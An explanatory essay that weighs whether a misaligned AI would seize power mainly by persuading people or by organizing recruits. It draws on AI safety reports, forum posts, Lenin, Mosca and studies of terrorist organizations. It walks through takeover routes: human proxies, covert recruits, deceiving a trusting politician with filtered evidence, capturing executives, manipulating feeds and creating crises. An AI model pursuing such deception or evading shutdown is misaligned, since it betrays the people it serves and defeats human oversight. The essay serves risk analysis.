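# Whether a misaligned AI would gain power mainly by organizing people or by persuading them

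## What persuasion and organization mean, and why an AI might need people

People who study the risks of advanced AI discuss the possibility that an AI system could seek and keep power over humans. In most accounts, the AI gets help from people. It might persuade them to help by changing their minds, or it might organize people who were already willing to do the work, whether for pay, out of conviction or for their own advantage. Researchers disagree about which ability would matter more, and the argument draws on the history of revolutions as well as on computer science.

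### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines misalignment slightly more loosely, as any tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. It also describes a small example of how such goals arise. Researchers trained an AI agent, meaning software that acts on its own, to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same reward, so nobody could have told from the results which goal the agent was learning.

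That agent was harmless, but the worry about takeover concerns systems that can plan over long periods. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out the argument that such a system would have an incentive to hide its real objective until humans could no longer interfere. A second argument is that money, computing and influence help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might all end up seeking them. Philosophers call this tendency instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) identifies a gap in this argument. Showing that power would be useful to an AI does not show that the AI would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain it. Comparing persuasion with organization does not close that gap, because the comparison only concerns what an AI's success would depend on if it did seek power.

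Takeover means that an AI, or several AIs acting together, gains power that people can no longer take back. It is a narrower term than "loss of control", which is more common in policy documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for any scenario in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, including scenarios in which they gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control through disruption caused by AI, even if no AI gains control. For example, if faulty software wrecked a country's power grid and its government collapsed, people would have lost control without an AI takeover.

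### What an AI would lack

An AI that sought power could probably have many copies of itself working for it. Karnofsky (2022) estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Each copy could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, but much of what people do can't be done that way.

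An AI might need people for physical work, such as making chips, connecting substations and replacing failed drives. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expresses this dependence as a number. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive as long as humans receive a minimum share, enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Below that share, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level. A θ of 0 means the AI depends completely on people, and a θ of 1 means it doesn't depend on them at all. As an invented example, suppose the minimum share is 0.3 and θ is 0.2. An AI that leaves humans their share uses the remaining 0.7 at full productivity and produces 0.7. An AI that seizes everything is only one fifth as productive and produces 0.2, so even an AI that cared nothing for people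 would leave them the minimum share. AI would no longer need people if it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing.

Legal identity is a weaker constraint. A lease, a bank account or a company registration normally requires a person's name, and Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property on an AI's behalf. Because humans would officially own the property, the authorities might find it hard to detect what was going on. Karnofsky's essay also gives reasons to think an AI could do some of this alone, by signing contracts digitally, wiring funds and renting server time while posing as an ordinary customer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. That finding predates the current generation of models, so it may no longer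 hold, or may not hold for long.

An AI might also need people to give it access. The report names three features of an AI's surroundings that affect how much damage it could do: how critical the systems around it are, which channels it can act through, and what it has permission to do. People decide all three. An administrator who widens an AI's permissions, or an executive who connects it to a payment system, gives it access it would otherwise have to steal. Karnofsky thinks security holes are common enough to make stealing access realistic too.

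The law gives people the votes in elections, in parliaments and on company boards. An AI that needed a statute repealed or a chief executive replaced would have to work through the people who hold those votes, unless it could falsify the count.

Finally, an AI might need command of armed forces, which matters most if a government tries to shut it down. Karnofsky imagines that AIs might already be operating drones and other equipment, might strike a deal with a government, or might threaten leaders into cooperating. In the last two cases, soldiers still obey a human. A proxy is a human leader through whom an AI would hold power. The post *slightly super persuasion will do*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that a proxy with the authority of a twentieth-century dictator would be enough, since such rulers could order their subjects to build whatever infrastructure their armies required.

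How long an AI would need people depends on its goal. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, considered the most extreme goal, human extinction, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the key physical systems, could persuade humans to help while it hid its actions, and could carry on without humans afterwards. Takeover requires less independence from humans, because an AI that held power securely could go on using human labour for decades, as human rulers do.

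### A petition and a strike

Suppose the workers at a warehouse are badly paid, and one of them starts a petition. She has to convince people that the complaint is fair and worth signing, and each signature counts by itself. If she hoped for a thousand signatures and gets nine hundred, she still has a respectable petition.

A strike over the same complaint is a problem of organization. Most of the workers already want the raise, and many would walk out if they could count on the others. Somebody has to set the hour, put pickets at every gate, raise a fund for those who can't miss a week's wages, and check that the night shift stayed home. If the night shift turns up and the lorries leave full, the strike fails, however strongly the workers feel about the raise.

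The petition depends mostly on persuasion, which means using communication to change what people believe, want or feel loyal to. The strike depends mostly on organization, which means turning people's existing willingness into coordinated action. Organization has three parts. Tasking is splitting a goal into jobs, such as running the pickets or the fund, and giving each to someone able to do it. Monitoring is checking whether people, such as the night shift, did what they were asked to do. Coordinating is fitting together the timing and content of many people's work, so that everyone walks out at the same hour.

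Under these definitions, hiring someone counts as organization. A courier who delivers a parcel for a fee already wanted money, so nobody had to change her opinions. If an AI arranged the delivery, she is a recruit, meaning a person who acts for an AI, whether or not she knows it.

Some methods are harder to classify as organization or persuasion. Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and genuine promises of better treatment later as ways an AI might win human allies. Manipulation and deception are plainly persuasion. Threats and promises, like wages, work on fears and wishes people already have, but people also have to believe them, and convincing them takes persuasion. Recruiting in general involves both organization and persuasion. Even when every worker is willing to strike, someone needs to convince each of them that the others will strike too.

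Political movements also combine persuasion and organization, on a larger scale. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin, the Russian revolutionary who led the Bolsheviks, described how a small radical circle grew. Its propaganda won the sympathy of workers and some educated people, the sympathizers gave money, and the circle's committee recruited new members from among them. The circle gained people and money through persuasion, then put them to use through organization.

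In *Where to Begin?*, Lenin (1901) called for an all-Russian party newspaper that would both spread ideas and act as an organizer. He compared it to the scaffolding round a building, which lets the builders communicate, divide up the work and see what they have achieved together. The articles were meant to persuade readers. Producing the paper also required people to supply copy from every region and distribute the printed issues despite police surveillance, and this routine would create a network of local party workers who were in touch with one another and used to doing assigned jobs on time. Lenin also proposed a form of monitoring, in the sense used here, because the frequency and regularity of printing and distribution would show how well the party had built up this side of its work.

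Writing on AI risk tends to name persuasion but not organization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives persuasion its own entry in a table of capabilities relevant to loss of control, but lists delegating tasks as one item under "agentic capabilities". Vermeer's four requirements also include persuading humans to help, but have no separate entry for directing them once they agree. This may only be because persuasion is easier to picture, but it means readers have to check whether a claim about "persuasion" refers to changing minds or to getting help by any route.

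### The principal–agent problem

Anyone who relies on other people's work faces what economists call the principal–agent problem: it is hard to get someone to act in your interest when their interests differ from yours and you see only part of what they do. For example, a homeowner wants a roof that lasts thirty years, but her roofer wants to finish by Friday, and she cannot see the work under the tiles. She can inspect the job halfway through, hold back part of the payment until after the first heavy rain, or look for a roofer who takes pride in his work. Each of these has drawbacks, and none fully solves the problem.

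An AI with recruits would be in the homeowner's position, but often less able to see what they were doing. A recruit could take the money and do nothing, do the job badly, or go to the police. A proxy is even riskier, because a leader who has gained office with an AI's help may keep the office and stop working with the AI.

Persuasion and organization address different parts of this problem. Persuasion brings recruits' interests closer to the AI's, and a recruit who sincerely shares its aims needs less watching. Organization includes monitoring, which lets the AI see more of what recruits do, and careful tasking, which limits the damage any one disloyal person can do. *slightly super persuasion will do* is mainly about persuasion, but at one point it predicts that AI-run surveillance, an organizational remedy, will ease principal–agent problems for future dictators.

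### What would make one ability the main lever

An AI that relied on people would need some persuasive ability to get recruits to answer its messages and some organizing ability to make use of their answers. Since both are necessary, a more useful question is how much the AI would gain from exceeding human skill at each. The main lever is the ability whose reduction to the level of the best humans would most lower the AI's chance of takeover, with its other abilities held fixed.

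The test starts with a hypothetical AI that persuades as well as the best human persuaders and organizes as well as the best human organizers. We then ask whether the chance of takeover would rise more if only its persuasion became superhuman or if only its organizing did. The ability that raises the chance more counts as the AI's main means of gaining power.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a misaligned AI has a 2% chance of gaining power if its persuasion and organization are both at the human level, 5% if only its persuasion is superhuman, 12% if only its organization is superhuman, and 20% if both are. Superhuman persuasion alone adds three percentage points, and superhuman organization alone adds ten. Removing one ability from the AI that has both gives the same ranking, since the chance falls to 12% without superhuman persuasion and to 5% without superhuman organization. The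 two methods always agree on the order because each depends only on which of the two middle figures is larger. If both of those figures were close to 2%, neither ability would raise the chance much by itself.

Nobody can run this experiment, and even as a thought experiment it is hard to set up fairly. There is no common scale for comparing an AI that is somewhat more persuasive than any human with one that is somewhat better organized, so a generous assumption about either ability can decide the result. The fairest comparison sets both abilities at levels that a single AI might plausibly reach at about the same time, so current evidence on both is relevant.

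### 1917 and the three positions

The historical argument usually begins with the vanguard party, Lenin's model in which committed, disciplined activists lead a larger movement. The Bolsheviks adopted this model and took power in Russia in 1917 against rivals with wider popular support. Their victory became the standard example of organization beating popularity.

Some people think organization would matter more because willing people are already plentiful, so an AI would gain most from an unusual ability to task, monitor and coordinate them. Others think persuasion would matter more because an AI that could sway a few well-placed decision-makers could get most of what it lacked through them. *slightly super persuasion will do* and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* both support the view that persuasion would matter more. A third group thinks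 neither would decide the outcome, which would depend on how much an AI still needs people, which Mohseni calls θ, and on what people could do to stop it.

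## The case that organization would matter more

The case that an AI would gain power mainly by organizing people starts from an old observation about politics, that small, coordinated groups have often beaten larger, uncoordinated ones. If this also holds for groups directed by an AI, the AI could gain power with a modest number of willing people, provided it directed them well.

### Organized minorities

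Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political theorist, made the classic case for the importance of organization in *The Ruling Class* (first published in Italian in 1896). He held that a minority rules every society because it is organized. A hundred people with a common plan will defeat a thousand without one, because they never have to face the thousand all at once. The larger the population, the harder it is for the majority to combine against its rulers. Mosca applied the same reasoning to dictators and kings. According to Burnham's *The Machiavellians* (1943), he argued that even a ruler who seems all-powerful depends on a group to enforce his rules, and would have to create another if he got rid of it. An AI that held power through a proxy would also depend on the proxy's enforcers.

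*How Organized Minorities Defeat Disorganized Majorities* (Masket, 2014) retells a smaller example that the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider used in 1942. A dozen boys want to elect a leader, and each votes for himself, so nobody wins. Then one boy agrees to vote for another in return for favours later. The second boy now wins with two votes, since nobody else has more than one, even though no one has changed his mind about who would lead best.

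The trick works only while the other ten stay uncoordinated, because three boys could make the same kind of deal and take the office away. The advantage comes from being better organized than one's opponents. An AI's opponents would include governments, armies and companies, which are already well organized, so Mosca's comparison of a hundred organized people with a thousand unorganized ones somewhat overstates the AI's advantage.

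A small group can also take over organizations that other people have built. Selznick (1960), in *The organizational weapon*, a study of Bolshevik strategy first published in 1952, examined how communist parties did this with labour unions and other voluntary associations. According to the sociologist Herbert Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, the communists aimed less to indoctrinate the masses than to win control of groups that already functioned, such as unions, veterans' organizations and youth groups. They relied on a "combat party", an elite of trained and disciplined agents who had to gain access to a group, neutralize rival leaders, get people to accept their new authority as legitimate, and then get the group to act as the party wanted. The members of a captured union had joined for their own reasons, and the party used their existing willingness for a new purpose.

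Persuasion still matters in this account, because people have to accept the new authority and the combat party's own members needed thorough indoctrination before anyone could rely on them. An AI might have an advantage over Lenin in building that disciplined core, because it could fill much of it with copies of itself instead of persuading people one after another. That assumes the copies would keep pursuing the same goal and cooperate with one another, which is plausible for identical systems but far from certain.

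Blumer's review admired Selznick's book but said it gave too little attention to the many cases in which communist tactics failed. Without those cases, nobody can tell how often the method works. Harris's review, *Old Fables in New Jargon* (1952), attacked the book from a Marxist position. Harris argued that Lenin's actual party allowed factions and open criticism, so it was much less machine-like than Selznick claimed. Harris also denied that organization has any independent force, because different classes and conditions produce different kinds of party, and asked why French communists stayed loyal to Moscow if the communist leaders merely wanted power. Harris had a political interest in separating Lenin from Stalin, but the question is a good one. If the discipline came from shared belief, an AI that copied the party's structure without the belief might not get the discipline.

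The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave organization an even larger role. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), he argued that communism's strength lay in Lenin's theory of the party. He considered its economics hopelessly out of date and its appeal as a creed weaker than that of nationalism. One of his cases was Bolivia, where by 1964 President Víctor Paz Estenssoro had lost the support of the miners and the urban intelligentsia but kept that of the peasants, who had gained land from the revolution of 1952. When the professional army he had rebuilt turned on him, the peasant militia was too weak and too indifferent to come quickly to his aid, and the army removed him easily. In Mexico in 1923, by contrast, President Álvaro Obregón had put down a military revolt by rallying peasant militias and labour battalions. Both presidents had peasant support, but only Obregón could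 turn it into military force when he needed it. The Bolivian militia's indifference was partly a failure of persuasion, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organization.

Huntington's claim was mostly about what happens after a revolution. He wrote that communist movements had overthrown few traditional regimes, and that their distinctive achievement was to build lasting governments where authority had already collapsed. By his count, the Soviet Union had largely imposed eight of the fourteen communist governments then in existence. His evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how organized groups keep power than how they get it, and a takeover requires both.

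### What an AI might do better

None of these writers had AI in mind. An AI version of the argument comes close to appearing in a comment on the LessWrong post about slightly superhuman persuasion. The commenter guesses that a dedicated team of five slightly above-average people would be formidable if they had different skills and could trust one another through a shared AI intermediary. The comment gives the example of going viral on social media, which takes technical skill to work out how a platform ranks posts and social skill to exploit the answer, and few people have both.

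The commenter offers a hunch without evidence and doesn't weigh organization against persuasion. They imagine several talented people becoming attached to a likeable AI, which is not necessarily very clever and serves more as a rallying point than as a mastermind. Still, the group's strength comes mainly from how well its members fit together. One could build a stronger version of the argument by asking what limits human leaders in assigning tasks, monitoring people and coordinating them.

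A leader who splits a plan into jobs has to know what each person can do, explain what is wanted and answer questions when something unexpected happens. One person can do this well for only a few others, so larger groups add layers of deputies. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, read ninety memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups, and sixty-five of the memoirs described three or more levels of authority. Each extra level is another point at which instructions can go wrong. An AI with many copies could assign one to each recruit and do without most of the deputies.

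*Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) models two problems that arise when leaders delegate. The leader knows which action would serve the cause best. The operative doesn't, and even if he did, he would prefer a somewhat different action because his aims differ from the leader's. Suppose a campaign's leaflets ought to go out on the 20th, but the volunteer would rather deliver them three days early because he has weekend plans. If nobody tells him the date, he may get it wrong even if he is perfectly loyal. If somebody does, he may still go on the 17th. Once he knows that his aims differ from the leader's, he also has some reason to doubt what the leader tells him about the date. An AI that assigned tasks better would help with the missing information, but the difference in aims would remain, and the AI would have to narrow it by persuasion or make up for it by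 monitoring.

Monitoring works on people who care only about their own gain, provided that

p × L ≥ b,

where p is the chance of being caught shirking, L is what the person loses if caught, and b is what the person gains by shirking. As an illustration, suppose a recruit saves $50 worth of effort by not doing a job. If the AI catches shirkers one time in ten, the recruit must stand to lose at least $500, because 0.1 × $500 = $50. If the AI catches them half the time, $100 is enough.

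An AI can't easily sue anyone or call the police, so the largest L it could impose would often be the pay it withholds. If the fee is $100 on completion, L is $100, and the AI has to catch at least half of all shirkers. A human supervisor with dozens of scattered workers might struggle to check that often. The requirement rises if the AI also mistakenly withholds pay from a share q of the recruits who did the job honestly. The condition then becomes (p − q) × L ≥ b, because honest recruits face a penalty too. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the recruit must have $125 at stake instead of $100.

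Persuasion can also help meet this condition, by lowering b. A recruit who believed in the cause might gain only $10 from shirking, and then a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 would keep her at work. Cutting b to a fifth has the same effect as multiplying p by five, so the condition itself doesn't favour organization. The case for organization therefore depends on an AI finding it easier to raise p than to lower b.

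Having many copies doesn't by itself show that an AI would gain more power by organizing people than by persuading them, since it could also use its copies to hold a separate conversation with everyone it wanted to persuade. The best reply is that copies would remove a tighter limit on organization than on persuasion. A human speaker can already reach millions through print or broadcasting, but nobody has found a way to give millions of people an attentive supervisor each. That reply seems right for speeches, but less so for persuasion that needs a long personal conversation, which nobody has been able to offer to millions either. An AI's advantage in monitoring people is also likely to be smaller for physical work, which it might see only through photographs that recruits chose to send. Only trials of AI managers can settle how well an AI would supervise people.

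The work of coordinating a group grows faster than the group does. If everyone has to deal with everyone else, five people have ten relationships to maintain, ten people have forty-five, and a hundred have 4,950. If everyone deals with a single intermediary instead, a hundred people need only a hundred relationships. A human intermediary would soon run out of time, but an AI could talk to all hundred at once, notice that one person was running late and change the other ninety-nine schedules within minutes. The recruits would still have to trust the AI, so this arrangement replaces many small problems of persuasion with one large one, and it gives the whole group a single point of failure.

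### When every part has to work

Better organization helps most with tasks that fail if any one part fails. Suppose a plan needs ten people to each do a different job. If each is 80% reliable and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If closer supervision makes each person 95% reliable, the chance rises to about 60%.

Now suppose a rival AI is worse at supervising but better at persuading, so it recruits a second team of ten with the same 80% reliability. The chance that at least one of its two teams succeeds is only 20%. It would need about eight teams, or eighty people, to match the ten with better supervision. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any plan with many necessary parts, and it gets stronger as the number of parts grows.

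The comparison is a little unfair to persuasion, because splitting extra people into separate teams uses them inefficiently. If the rival instead assigned two people to each job, with either able to do it alone, each job would succeed 96% of the time and the whole plan 66% of the time. Twenty persuaded people would then slightly outperform ten well-supervised ones. But assigning backups is part of organizing, so the gain from 20% to 66% comes from organization. Backups also don't help with jobs that fail if any one person fails, such as guarding a door that either guard can open.

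Organization loses this advantage in additive tasks such as collecting votes. An AI with a hundred supporters gets 80 votes if they are 80% reliable and 95 if they are 95% reliable, but it could also get 95 by persuading nineteen more people at 80% reliability. The advantage also disappears when everything depends on a single official's decision, because there is no chain of jobs whose odds multiply, and better supervision only raises the odds from 80% to 95%. The argument therefore applies more to tasks with many necessary parts, such as running a supply chain or a strike, than to winning an election or a chief executive's confidence.

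The result also depends on the failures being independent. If the ten recruits fail for a shared reason, such as a news report that frightens all of them, they tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the plan works 80% of the time with the less reliable team and 95% with the more reliable one. Better supervision then makes a modest difference, whereas with independent failures it made the plan more than five times as likely to succeed. An AI intermediary would itself cause some shared failures. If there were a 20% chance that the authorities cut it off from everyone at once, the well-supervised team's chance of success would fall from 60% to 48%. Copies of one system might also make the same mistake with every recruit, in which case more copies wouldn't help.

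### The price of supervision

So far the example has ignored secrecy, and a misaligned AI would probably need some. Human groups have found it difficult to supervise people in secret. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, Shapiro (2013) used the principal–agent problem to explain why a group as deadly as al-Qaeda in Iraq relied on so much paperwork. He argues that leaders can't control their members without instructions, reports and accounts, all of which can lead the authorities to the group. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) describes two resulting trade-offs. Leaders give up security when they control how members use violence and when they check how members spend money.

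The paperwork can be ordinary. Shapiro and Siegel quote a letter from the late 1990s in which al-Qaeda's military commander scolded a colleague who had drawn 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000, kept the rest and never given the accountant a voucher. Such records can do a group great damage if the police find them. In November 1986 French police found a large cache of papers from ETA, the Basque separatist group, in a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used them for a series of raids. The following year French police caught one of ETA's top leaders, who was carrying a chart of the organization.

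Groups took these risks because their members were hard to control. Of the ninety memoirs that Shapiro and Siegel read, fifty-seven described significant conflicts between what leaders wanted and what members did, and twenty-five mentioned monitoring that left records the authorities could use. The sample isn't random, since few people write memoirs of this kind. The second figure may well be too low, because memoir writers tend to leave out dull administrative detail.

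Clearer explanations wouldn't have ended these conflicts. In one of Shapiro's examples, the leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist group in Southeast Asia, ordered one of its regional commands in 1999 to send fighters to Ambon, in Indonesia, where communal violence had broken out. Members had the same facts as their leader, but they resisted for months because they thought the conflict was about migration and politics, not religion. Shapiro also notes that the people best at violence tend to want more of it than their leaders do, a problem Lenin complained of among his own party's recruits. An AI that hired people for a rare skill might likewise find that they had strong views about how to use it.

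An AI that remembered everything itself would still leave records, because it has to store its memory somewhere. A complete log of instructions, payments and results would be more useful to an investigator than ETA's chart. But if the AI forgot its recruits' histories, it would lose much of the control that made it a good organizer. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, threats to punish bad work are credible only if leaders can recall what each member did and members can tell whether the leaders are being consistent. The model covers the common situation in which a job may fail through laziness or bad luck, so leaders need a track record to tell the difference.

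Any recruit might inform the authorities. If each of 100 recruits independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten recruits it is about 10%. This partly favours organization, because a well-supervised group can be smaller. The eight teams in the earlier example had eighty members in total, which gives a 55% chance of exposure. But persuasion may protect a large group better. If sincere belief cut each recruit's chance of informing to 0.1%, the risk for 100 recruits would fall from 63% to under 10%, and supervision alone seems unlikely to achieve that.

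An AI's recruits, however, might not know whom they were serving. A courier who believes she works for an ordinary firm has no reason to go to the police. Members of terrorist groups usually know what they have joined, so Shapiro's evidence about those groups may overstate the danger an AI would face from informers.

The reply has limits. A person who doesn't know the purpose of a job can still find it odd and report it, and investigators can put several such reports together. She also can't use good judgment when circumstances change, which brings back the problem of missing information in Shapiro's model. The AI must either send her more instructions, which creates more records, or accept more mistakes. Some kinds of help are also hard to give unknowingly. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows roughly what he is doing, whoever sent the order. And if the AI gave recruits false beliefs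 about their employer, it relied on deception, which is a form of persuasion.

Shapiro's trade-off may also be less rigid than it sounds. Marone pointed to an exception in Shapiro's own book. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, reorganized and became more secure without losing much control. Shapiro credited "new organizational technology" and thought such innovations were rare. Marone wondered whether they are, and whether the trade-off depends on the tools a group has. An AI that could direct many people at once would be a new organizational technology. But one favourable case from the 1970s can't show that such an AI would loosen the trade-off, and the police would have AI too.

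The risk of supervising members also depends on how hard the authorities are looking. Shapiro uses four conditions to explain how severe the trade-offs are: government pressure, how far members' aims differ from their leaders', how precisely the group has to use violence, and how unsure members are about what would help the cause. A group under little pressure can supervise its members closely at little risk, as any lawful employer does. An AI with a proxy in office might reach that position. Close supervision would be riskiest before then, while people could still shut the AI down.

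## The case that persuasion would matter more

People who think persuasion would matter more focus mainly on the period before an AI has a proxy in office. They think the AI's survival during that period depends on who trusts it and who would object to switching it off.

### Winning people over

The simplest argument is that nobody can organize people who haven't agreed to take part. Lenin's radical circle had to win sympathizers before it could give them jobs, and an AI would also start without members. It could hire couriers without persuading them of anything, but money may not win over a security engineer who would risk prison by helping, and it can't easily buy public opposition to shutting the AI down.

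This shows that persuasion comes first, but not that it would be the AI's main way of gaining power. That would be true only if few people were already willing to help and persuading others took unusual skill.

The post *slightly super persuasion will do* somewhat weakens its own case by arguing that followers would be easy to find, since some users have already damaged their lives for the sake of a chatbot persona. If chatbots can win followers without much planning, superhuman persuasion would add less, and putting the followers to use might be harder than finding them. One possible reply is that these are the wrong followers. A commenter on the post thought that security experts and engineers, who would be the most useful, seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to an AI, though this impression came from online posts and not a survey.

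The post also acknowledges that adults have been hard to convert and that religions have grown more through births, conquest and official adoption. It predicts that an AI would do better because a god that answers prayers is easier to believe in, and it suggests that an AI could target children if adults resisted. But raising a generation of followers would take many years, during which people could still shut the AI down.

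### Capturing a few leaders

An AI might not need many followers if the few it had were powerful. A chief executive or a president can direct thousands of people, so an AI that won over one of them would gain an organization that already had staff, money, legal standing and ways of checking work.

According to *slightly super persuasion will do*, the first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, think well of things they helped to make. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere, so a company whose head had been persuaded could spread spyware through that code, and could also reach close to a billion people through its chat products. The post assumes that these executives would be fairly easy to persuade, but its evidence is mostly guesswork about their character.

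*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a more careful account, in which the AI earns trust over a long period. In its example, a politician once ignored her AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tells her, falsely, that a longtime adviser is undermining her. Other evidence seems to support the claim. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report criticizes his record, and constituents have emailed to demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. Much of this evidence comes from the same AI or has passed through it. When she asks for the other side, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments.

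The politician has good reason to trust the AI, which has usually been right. According to the post, a rival AI probably wouldn't protect her, because it might collude with the first or never see the lie. The post also argues that officials who distrust their AIs would probably work more slowly and fall behind those who don't.

In the comments on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a reader objected that human technical advisers also have biases and exaggerate the threats in their own fields, but democracies have survived them. The author replied that an AI would have far more reach, because it would summarize most of what a politician read and advise many of her colleagues. The reader accepted that people would be tempted to defer to such a capable AI, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

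That objection matters for the comparison with organization. If a politician trusts an AI because it was right about the bridges, cutting its persuasive skill to the human level might barely reduce its influence, since its power in this story comes from good judgment and control over information. Persuasive skill matters more when the AI has to explain away a mistake or discredit someone who has caught it lying.

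*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes an AI that is secretly loyal to its company's chief executive and helps put him in power. It writes his speeches, advises him on his appearance and tells him what to post. It also adjusts social media rankings so that people see more good news about him. It helps his rivals too, but less well, and subtly sabotages them at important moments. The AI isn't misaligned from the chief executive's point of view, but a misaligned AI could use the same methods to put a human proxy in power.

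A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that such gentle methods could multiply anyone's odds of becoming a dictator by more than about ten. Whether that is enough depends on the person's starting odds, since multiplying the odds by ten would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance to only about 1% but a 10% chance to about 53%. The commenter also guessed that TikTok could never have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power, although it controlled what millions of people saw.

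Kastner replied that the chief executive already has power and prestige, which would put him closer to the second case. Kastner also tentatively suggested that the AI might need only the political skill of the best humans, if it knew what everyone wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. This makes the scenario easier to believe, but it means that much of the AI's success would come from information and coordination.

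*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online post about a slow takeover through public opinion, argues that capturing a few leaders would be too dangerous for an AI. Winning over only some of a company's leaders could split the company, so the AI would have to win over all the important ones at nearly the same time. Even then, legislators, the public or foreign governments might shut it down. If the AI had an 80% chance of persuading each of five leaders, and the chances were independent, it would persuade all five only 33% of the time. Any leader who refused could also raise the alarm.

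### Whether this concedes the rival view

An AI that gained power by capturing a company would not itself need to be good at organizing, because the company's managers would go on assigning and checking work. If it could persuade the chief executive, it would have the use of the company's warehouse even if it couldn't draw up a warehouse rota. One could object that organization is still what matters in this case, and Mosca's point that organized groups rule does hold, but the AI would be relying on the managers' skill at organizing.

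How much an AI gains by capturing a leader depends on what it wants the organization to do. If the chief executive orders more servers, employees will probably buy them. If he orders them to turn off the system that monitors the AI, some will ask why, and one may call a journalist. The AI would then have to persuade those employees as well or divide the work into harmless-looking jobs, which is tasking. Capturing leaders is therefore most useful to an AI that needs only decisions a leader might have made anyway.

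Some people define persuasion more broadly, which makes the persuasion view easier to defend. In the discussion of *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, one contributor concluded that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion. The target only has to believe that the promise or threat is real, not that the request is good. On that definition, persuasion covers much of what the other side calls organization, since bribing an executive is much like hiring a courier.

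### Proxies and crises

*slightly super persuasion will do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend compared power to an efficient market, in which any easy gain disappears because so many people are looking for it. The friend also argued that a hacker can take over a computer suddenly, but people notice strange events and push back. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over countries despite this resistance, so a superintelligent AI could do the same through human proxies. The author expects such an AI to find quicker routes, and offers this one only to show that takeover is possible.

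The AI would begin by backing several proxies, then give more help to those who made progress. It would also need a crisis. Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and the post argues that an AI could wait too. It might not have to wait long, because widespread use of AI could cause a crisis through mass unemployment. The misaligned AI could also try to create a crisis, and the post describes much of Leninism as advice on making a stable society unstable.

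The friend's side could answer that even dictators have to work within limits set by other people. The post accepts this but points out that Stalin still got an atomic bomb built. It also argues that these men were not merely lucky, since Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance, although Bonaparte was more of an opportunist. Open, calculated ambition on that scale is rare in the population but much more common among dictators, which the post takes as evidence that it helped them.

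This kind of ambition probably did help dictators gain power, but they are a selected sample. Suppose a thousand people in a country have this ambition, one of them becomes dictator, and nobody without it ever does. Every dictator then has the trait, but only 0.1% of the people with it become dictators. Historians write far more about the one who succeeded than about the other 999.

Backing several proxies would only partly solve the problem. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, an AI would need about 693 independent proxies for an even chance that at least one succeeded. If each also had a 1% chance of exposing the AI, exposure would be almost certain. If the AI's help raised each proxy's chance of success to 5%, fourteen would be enough, and the risk of exposure would be about 13%. The plan therefore works only if the AI can greatly improve each proxy's chances. The proxies would also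 have to seek different offices, since rivals for the same office would reduce each other's chances.

The precedents don't separate the effect of persuasion from that of organization either. Lenin had a disciplined party, Bonaparte had an army, and Hitler had both a party and a paramilitary force.

*Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* offers a different reply to the claim that societies adapt. It argues that the most destructive beliefs have usually died out along with the communities that held them. If ideas come to spread mainly among AIs, beliefs that destroy human communities could keep spreading, just as a virus that lives mostly in one species can stay deadly to another. This is a reason to doubt the protection that cultures build up over generations, but it doesn't address the friend's main point that people would notice a campaign for power and resist it while it was happening.

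### Devotion in place of supervision

Persuasion could also make up for weak supervision. A true believer may do the job even if the AI never checks on her, because she would be ashamed to let the cause down. This would be especially useful for physical work, and less checking would leave fewer records for the police.

Devoted followers may also act without being asked. According to *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, they would spread the message themselves, and the more competent ones would bring benefits that attracted others. A believer might recruit her friends without the pay or direction that an AI would have to give a hired recruiter.

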